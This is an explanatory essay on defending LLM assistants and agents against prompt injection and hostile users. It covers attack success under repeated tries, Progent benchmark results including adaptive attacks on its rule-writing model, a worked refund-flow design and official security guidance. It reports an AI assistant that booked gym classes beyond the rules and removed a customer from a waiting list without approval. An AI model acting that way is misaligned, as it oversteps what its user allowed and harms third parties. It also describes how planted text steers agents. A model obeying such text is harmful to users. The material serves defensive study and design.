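The GAO's investigators had up to 12 hours, and few attackers stop after one refusal. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 that show persistence helps attackers. The attacker planted text in material the model read while writing code, and adapted it from one try to the next. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one try, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred.

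If every try had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten tries and 99% in a hundred. The reported figures are lower, and much lower at a hundred tries, so some attack goals must be much harder to achieve than others.

A simple model fits all three figures. Suppose that 37% of the goals are out of reach and that each try at one of the others has a 7.5% chance of success:

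| Tries | Reported | Every try has the same chance | 37% of goals out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Three figures aren't enough to show that this model is right. Many other mixtures of easy and hard goals would fit about as well, and a hundred tries aren't enough to distinguish a goal that is out of reach from one that takes ten thousand. But the fit is a reason for some caution about the claim by Narisetty and colleagues that the probability of failure "climbs toward certainty under repetition". Nobody can tell from these figures whether it keeps climbing or levels off at 63%.

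For a developer, it hardly matters whether the limit is 63% or 100%. The single-try figure of 4.7% becomes less tolerable the more tries an attacker gets. Someone who plants text in a product review gets another try whenever the assistant retrieves it, but may never learn whether it worked. A hostile user gets a try with each message and sees the result at once.

The shop can limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, and the shop suspends an account after three flagged messages. An attacker then has a 14% chance of succeeding before she loses the account, compared with over 99% if she could make a hundred attempts. The limit is only as effective as the shop's ability to stop her from opening new accounts. It could also suspend an honest customer who keeps using a word that the filter wrongly flags.

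### Planted text against Progent

A limit on tool calls should be harder to beat than a filter. The attacker has to get the agent to do something harmful through calls that the rules allow, or else get the rules changed. Narisetty and colleagues tested this with Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules. Their agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and they used the banking, Slack and office tasks from AgentDojo. They ran each of the following conditions three times:

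- the agent without a defence, facing the benchmark's standard attack;
- the agent with Progent, facing the same attack;
- the agent with Progent, facing an adaptive attack of their own.

The adaptive attack targeted the language model that writes and updates Progent's rules, which is the only part of Progent that an attacker can influence with text.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent, standard attack |
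|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack didn't raise it. The agent's completion rate on the same tasks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The protected agent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

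A defence can reduce successful attacks by stopping the agent from doing much of anything. This may partly explain the Slack results, where the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before. The banking results are more convincing because the agent completed the same number of tasks with Progent as without it, while successful attacks fell by nine tenths.

No attack succeeded in the office tasks even without Progent, so they provide no evidence about security. Narisetty and colleagues checked that the planted text was reaching the model. In the case they describe, the agent read it and went on answering the user's question. They suggest that a small model asked to read and summarise tends to keep doing that. Including the office tasks lowers all the average attack success rates. For banking and Slack alone, the rate fell from about 39% to about 6% with Progent, and to about 4% under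 the adaptive attack. Progent also halved the number of office tasks completed, even though there were no successful attacks for it to prevent.

The 2.6% may reflect a poor attack rather than Progent's ability to withstand adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues think that text written to influence the rule-writing model probably had less effect on the agent, but they didn't check this by trying the same attack on the agent without Progent. On the banking tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the standard one, at 3.7% against 1.9%. They dismiss the increase as within one standard deviation, although it is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3 points). With three runs, it could still easily be chance.

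The small variation between the three runs shows only that the experiment is repeatable. All three used the same model, attacks and eight user tasks from each area, so they don't show what would happen with different ones. The researchers left out AgentDojo's travel tasks because the small model got stuck in long loops. A stronger agent would complete more tasks, but it would also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions.

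Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle as Progent, and they describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. Their figures resemble those of Progent's developers, Shi and colleagues, who also attacked the rule-writing model, with GPT-4o as the agent, and succeeded in roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of attempts. Both groups wrote their attacks by hand, and neither tested attacks that a program had optimised against the defence or attacks that use only the tool calls a task already permits. Narisetty and colleagues name the second kind as the next experiment.

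Another benchmark, AgentDyn, has tested Progent and CaMeL on more open-ended tasks that change as the agent works. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the tests revealed problems in assigning the right rules to realistic tasks, and the defences blocked too much legitimate work. This fits their own experiment, in which agents completed fewer tasks. On current evidence, the most common complaint about these systems is likely to be that they interfere with legitimate work. How well they withstand a determined attacker is still an open question.

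### Hostile customers and fixed flows

Progent protects an agent from text that outsiders plant. In the shop's refund flow, the attacker is instead a customer who is entitled to use it. She controls her messages, her claims about the lamp and the order number she enters.

If the flow sends only pre-written replies and code makes the payments, no attack should produce any other reply, so a test that looked only for such replies would mostly be a search for bugs. It would be more useful to count how often a tester gets the application to take an action that the flow permits but the tester has no right to request, such as cancelling a stranger's order.

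The 2026 experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which code let none of 166 forbidden requests reach a service, comes close to such a test. But the requests imitated ordinary customers, and the test data supplied each customer's identity and permissions. A hostile customer would try to change those facts, and could do so wherever the model fills them in from the customer's messages.

A customer gains from misleading the model about what she wants only if some flow gives her more than she could get by asking for it plainly. The shop can look for such flows by reading through all of its flows, without guessing what she might type.

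A hostile user can still attack the language model wherever it writes its own replies. If the flow hands her over to an agent that helps her choose a lamp, or lets a model write answers about delivery, rates like Cisco's become relevant for that part of the conversation. A tester with a week should probably spend most of it on those parts.

Repeated attempts also help an attacker more against some of these controls than others. A rule in the payment function rejects the 60-day-old lamp on the hundredth request as it did on the first, because nothing about the request has changed. A guard model or an intent classifier may give a new answer to each new wording. Progent falls in between. Rules that a person fixed in advance treat the same call the same way every time, but when a model writes the rules for each task, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually meet a set that is too permissive.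 The Progent experiment repeated the same attacks three times and didn't let an attacker try a hundred variations, so its 2.6% is best compared with the 4.7% in the Claude series, not the 63%.

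## Combining filters with controlled flow, and what it costs

Code can limit the assistant's actions, but it can't detect whether a reply about lamps is rude or wrong. A guard model can check for this, though not reliably. The shop should therefore enforce in code every limit that a programmer can state exactly, and use filters wherever the model writes free text.

In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues similarly recommended that developers combine their toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, with a model's safety training whenever possible instead of relying on the toolkit alone.

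### The shop's assistant with both

Suppose the assistant handles refunds, answers questions about delivery and helps customers choose a lamp. Refunds use pre-written replies, while the model writes the replies for the other two tasks. The application runs these checks in order:

| Check | Component | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the customer logged in? | Code | She can ask general questions only |
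| Is the message free of abuse and attacks? | Guard model | A fixed reply asks her to rephrase |
| Is the model's command on the permitted list? | Code | The application asks what she wants to do |
| Is the order hers, recent enough and below the ceiling? | Code | She gets a fixed refusal, or a member of staff if the price is too high |
| Do all links in the reply lead to the shop's own site? | Code | The application removes the link |
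| Does the reply keep to furniture and promise nothing about money? | Guard model | The model tries once more, then she gets a fixed reply |
| Does a delivery answer follow from the shop's delivery policy? | Guard model | She sees the policy itself |

The last three checks apply only to replies the model writes. If the guard model crashes or returns something the code can't interpret, the application can withhold those replies and still process refunds for customers who use a button or form.

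Controlling the refund flow also lets the shop use a more lenient input filter. An attack that gets past the filter can't cause a late refund, so the shop can set the threshold at 0.8 instead of 0.5 and block fewer customers by mistake. The output filter should be stricter, because it is the last check before a customer sees what the model wrote.

The response to a failed check matters too. In a sample flow from Rebedea and colleagues, the application deletes the model's reply and tells the user that her message breaks the moderation policy. That would be a mistake for the shop, because most of the customers it blocks will have done nothing wrong.

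The check on delivery answers also comes from their toolkit. A language model receives the reply and the passage it should be based on, and answers yes or no to whether the passage supports the reply. Models from 2023 were right about 80% of the time on a test in which half the answers were unsupported. Suppose the check is 80% accurate for both good and bad answers, and 50 of the shop's 1,000 delivery answers are wrong. It would catch 40 of the wrong answers and reject 190 correct ones. Current models are probably more accurate but will still raise some false alarms. If the application shows the delivery policy whenever the check fails, those 190 customers still get the right information, though they have to find it in the policy.

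### Three messages

A customer writes, "I could murder whoever designed this lamp. Can it go back?" The guard model may score the message 0.6 because of the word "murder", but that is below the threshold, so the message passes. The language model should then start the refund flow. If it starts the complaints flow instead, she will notice and ask again. If it's unclear whether she wants a refund or an exchange, the model can have the application ask her. Once she is in the refund flow, the code looks up her order and applies the 30-day limit, regardless of how she phrased her request.

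Another customer bought her lamp 60 days ago and is determined to get a refund. Even if she gets past the input filter and can make the model choose any command, she can only start a flow. The refund flow looks up the purchase date and rejects the request. If she enters the number of a stranger's recent order, the code finds that the order belongs to another account.

She has a better chance in the conversation about choosing a lamp. If she gets the model to insult the shop or promise her a discount, only the output filter can stop the reply, and it may well miss such a reply if she keeps trying. She would then have a screenshot, and perhaps a promise she could argue the shop should honour, but she would not get a refund.

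Her failed attempts also leave evidence. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Five requests for strangers' orders in ten minutes are much better evidence of hostility than one message that a guard model scored at 0.85.

Suppose the attacker plants an instruction in a product review, and a customer asks for advice on lamps. If isolated models reduce each review to a few fixed categories, the planted text can only produce a dishonest rating. But the shop may want richer answers and let the model that gives the advice read the reviews in full. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A reviewer can't look up orders or send emails for the shop, so a model that has read a review shouldn't be able to either.

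The planted text can then affect only the reply. The code removes outside links and the guard model may catch abuse, but neither is likely to detect that the reply recommends the wrong lamp. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares detecting mature attacks to detecting lies, often without the context needed to judge them. The shop would have to accept some biased advice or give up the richer answers.

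### False refusals and delay

Filters differ widely in how many legitimate messages they block. At the rates in earlier tests, out of 10,000 such messages Anthropic's 2026 weapons filter would refuse about 5, the two filters that Rebedea and colleagues tested would refuse about 200, and Qwen3Guard would refuse about 880. These figures can't be used to rank the filters, because Anthropic's looks for one narrow kind of harm and the Qwen3Guard figure comes from a collection of test prompts. But they vary enough that the shop has to measure the refusal rate on its own messages.

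The flow adds refusals of its own. If 5% of customers ask for something that no flow covers, 500 of the 10,000 get a fixed reply that doesn't help them. This could easily be the largest source of refusals, and changing a filter's threshold won't reduce it. Someone has to read the unanswered messages and write new flows, or the application has to pass these customers to staff.

The delay depends mostly on how many times the application calls a model and whether the calls have to wait for each other. Rebedea and colleagues estimated that NeMo Guardrails took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call. That estimate describes the 2023 version, which made a separate model call for each of its three stages, one after another. When a flow supplies the next step and the developer has written the reply, only the labelling call remains.

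For the shop, the numbers of calls would be roughly as follows, if the customer gives her order number at once:

| Design | Refusing a late refund | Answering a delivery question |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 calls to the main model | 1 call to the main model |
| Model with input and output filters | 2 to the main model, 2 to a guard | 1 to the main model, 2 to a guard |
| Combined design | 1 to the main model, 1 to a guard | 2 to the main model, 3 to a guard |

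A model working alone needs one call to request the order record and another to write the refusal. The combined design needs only one, because the code fetches the record and the refusal is already written. Flow control can therefore make an application cheaper to run for routine requests, but delivery questions cost more because they need five calls instead of one.

Some of these calls can run at the same time. The application can check a message while the main model chooses a command, since the command has no effect until the code acts on it. A fast guard such as HaloGuard 2.0 adds little delay, but waiting for the complete reply before checking it may add much more. If the main model writes 100 tokens a second, the customer waits five seconds before she sees any of a 500-token reply. A streaming guard can shorten that wait, but the application can't check the reply against the delivery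 policy until it is complete.

Checking facts without a source document costs more. Rebedea and colleagues had a model answer the same question several times, then used another call to check whether the answers agreed. In a small test of 20 questions with false premises, this raised the number that gpt-3.5-turbo handled acceptably from 13 to 19. Each extra answer costs about as much as the original. For the size or price of a lamp, the shop would do better to have code copy the figure from its catalogue.

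Controls on an agent's tool calls can add even more overhead. In the 2026 test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's model-written rules multiplied the number of model calls per task by about 15. The shop can avoid most of these extra calls by having a programmer write the rules once, since checking a fixed rule requires no model. CaMeL, which doesn't rewrite its rules during a task, used less than three times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

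### Design work and lost abilities

Fixed rules and pre-written replies save model calls because people do the work in advance. The shop has to write the flows, the replies, example messages for each flow and a policy for the guard model. Ready-made components are only a starting point. Rebedea and colleagues describe their sample applications as demonstrations and strongly recommend that developers customise and strengthen them.

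The shop also has to keep these parts consistent. If it extends the refund period from 30 to 45 days, someone has to change the payment code, the pre-written refusal and the documents the model uses to answer questions. If they forget the documents, the model's answers will still give the limit as 30 days, and the check on those answers will pass them because they match the old document. Using a single setting for the code and the templates prevents some of these mistakes.

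Customers lose some of the help a language model could give them. The woman who would keep her lamp if she got a few pounds off still can't arrange that with the assistant unless somebody writes a flow for it. The shop might decide that letting staff handle such requests is cheaper than designing a flow for each one.

### Which mix suits which application

How much control an application needs depends on whether the developer can list its tasks in advance and on how bad a single failure would be. The case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cover very different combinations of these two factors.

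In customer service, the developer can list most tasks, and a typical failure is a screenshot that embarrasses the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a topic classifier that refuses messages unrelated to furniture. They expect it to refuse some legitimate messages without severely reducing the chatbot's usefulness. Its weakness is that it judges each message as a whole, so a customer who asks about both a lamp and an election gets either both answers or neither.

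A stricter design compares each message with a list of requests that a customer might make, and carries out the one that matches. It can still choose the wrong request, but every request on the list should be safe to carry out. It also blocks any legitimate request that isn't similar to one on the list. For the shop, the list makes sense for refunds and orders, while a topic classifier is enough for conversations about lamps.

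Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the risk from the company's own documents low, partly because the company could probably trace a planted instruction to an employee. If there are too many documents to read by hand, they suggest screening them with a detector. The company could screen each document once, when someone adds it, so customers wouldn't have to wait for the check.

A chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their leaflets also has a narrow task, but one wrong sentence could harm a patient or break the law. If a leaflet mentions a slight chance of nausea, the chatbot must not answer "no" when a patient asks whether the drug will make her feel sick. Depending on the jurisdiction, even telling her to see a doctor could be a problem, because that is medical advice that doesn't come from the leaflet. An output filter would have to catch such errors nearly every time.

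Displaying only passages from the leaflet is therefore safer, although the model may leave out an important warning. The developer could reduce that risk by having code accompany every answer with the section on who shouldn't take the drug. A friendlier version has the model summarise the passages without seeing the patient's question, but the summary may contain mistakes.

A coding assistant handles a wide range of tasks, and its failures can be serious. It reads outside documentation, installs software and publishes code, so a planted instruction could lead it to leak secrets or install something malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider limiting it to trusted sources, which makes it much less useful, and asking the programmer to confirm sensitive steps, which defeats much of the purpose of automation. The programmer may also miss a harmful change in code that looks ordinary.

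Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it safest to give the assistant nothing from outside documentation except a strictly formatted list of functions. A company could combine this with a sandbox that limits which files and networks the assistant can reach, and require approval before code leaves the sandbox. They doubt that any single pattern will cover every threat, and recommend using several together.

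### Assistants for tasks nobody listed

People use general assistants for tasks that nobody anticipated, so a strict flow would defeat the product's purpose. OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for example, has an agent that acts for the user on whatever sites she needs. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the company also calls deterministic guarantees, which would hold every time, "challenging".

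Developers of these products rely on training, filters and human approval. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. But one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 succeeded in 50% of tests in which the user made a particular request.

OpenAI therefore added a control called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. The application then either shows the user the information and asks her to confirm, or blocks the transmission and has the assistant try another way. Safe Url resembles both a filter and flow control. It can miss some information because it has to recognise what is being sent, but it doesn't have to recognise the attacker's wording. OpenAI doesn't report how often Safe Url misses a leak or interrupts a legitimate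 task.

The company also suggests ways users can help limit the damage. According to The Decoder, these include staying logged out of websites where possible and giving the agent specific instructions instead of broad ones. Users who follow this advice do some of the flow control themselves, because the agent has less access and less to interpret, but they also get less use out of an open-ended assistant.

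### Asking a person to approve

When neither code nor a filter can reliably judge a step, the application can ask a person. Recommendations differ on how often it should. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends that users approve every operation by connected tools, including those that only read data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by security agencies from five countries, recommends requiring approval "where the cost of error is high", such as for deleting critical records, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

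The main objection to asking users for frequent approval is fatigue. Suppose an agent asks a user for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 5,000 is harmful. On average, she would see a harmful request once every 100 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. By then, she probably wouldn't be reading each request carefully.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support this objection with research on mental fatigue and on privacy notices in apps, which users stop reading when the notices annoy them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't measure how people supervise agents, so their argument is plausible but doesn't show how quickly attention declines. They also point out that the burden varies. A user can review an email draft fairly easily on a computer, but much less easily if a voice assistant reads it aloud. A database assistant may run many queries to answer one question, so approving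 each one soon becomes impractical.

Even an attentive person can't judge what the application doesn't show them. An email may contain private data that isn't visible on the screen, or a model may describe an action misleadingly after reading planted text. When the shop's code passes a large refund to a member of staff, it should show them the order from the shop's records, not just the model's summary.

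Approval is most useful before rare steps that are hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it couldn't reverse the removal. No attacker was involved. If the assistant had asked first, the user might have stopped it. But the user stood to gain from breaking the gym's rules, so the gym would be better protected if its own booking system enforced them.

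### What security agencies and developers recommend

Official advice in 2025 and 2026 puts more weight on limiting actions than on detecting attacks. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), tells developers to focus on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system does. He cites the CaMeL paper, from Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. He is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can reword the phrases without limit. He is also wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

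The NCSC has since extended this advice to agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that in May 2026 the NCSC recommended giving agents the least access they need for the shortest time. It also said an agent isn't ready for use if a company can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models acted without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it advised companies not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For riskier uses, it recommended sandboxes that block network connections by default and a way to halt the agent immediately.

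OpenAI similarly concludes that filtering inputs isn't enough and that developers should limit the effect of attacks that succeed. It gives the example of a support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will try to deceive her, so the company's systems cap the refunds she can give. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the same job would be subject to, and build those for the model.

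In its developer guide, OpenAI also recommends passing data between steps in fixed formats, such as a choice from a list, to leave less room for planted instructions. It calls its own input filters "not foolproof" but an effective first layer. Narisetty and colleagues cite OWASP's warning that an injection can also manipulate a guard model used as a filter.

OpenAI and the NCSC seem to disagree about how far better models will help. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person does, though using one may not always be feasible or affordable. The NCSC's David C considers language models "inherently confusable", and suggests that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for them. This makes little difference to what the shop should build today, because both recommend limits that hold when the model fails.

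The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. For repetitive work, its joint guidance also suggests considering alternatives that may carry less risk than an agent. For example, the shop could put a "Return this item" button next to each order on its website. The button would run the same refund code as the assistant, without a model that could misread a message or be attacked through its prompt.
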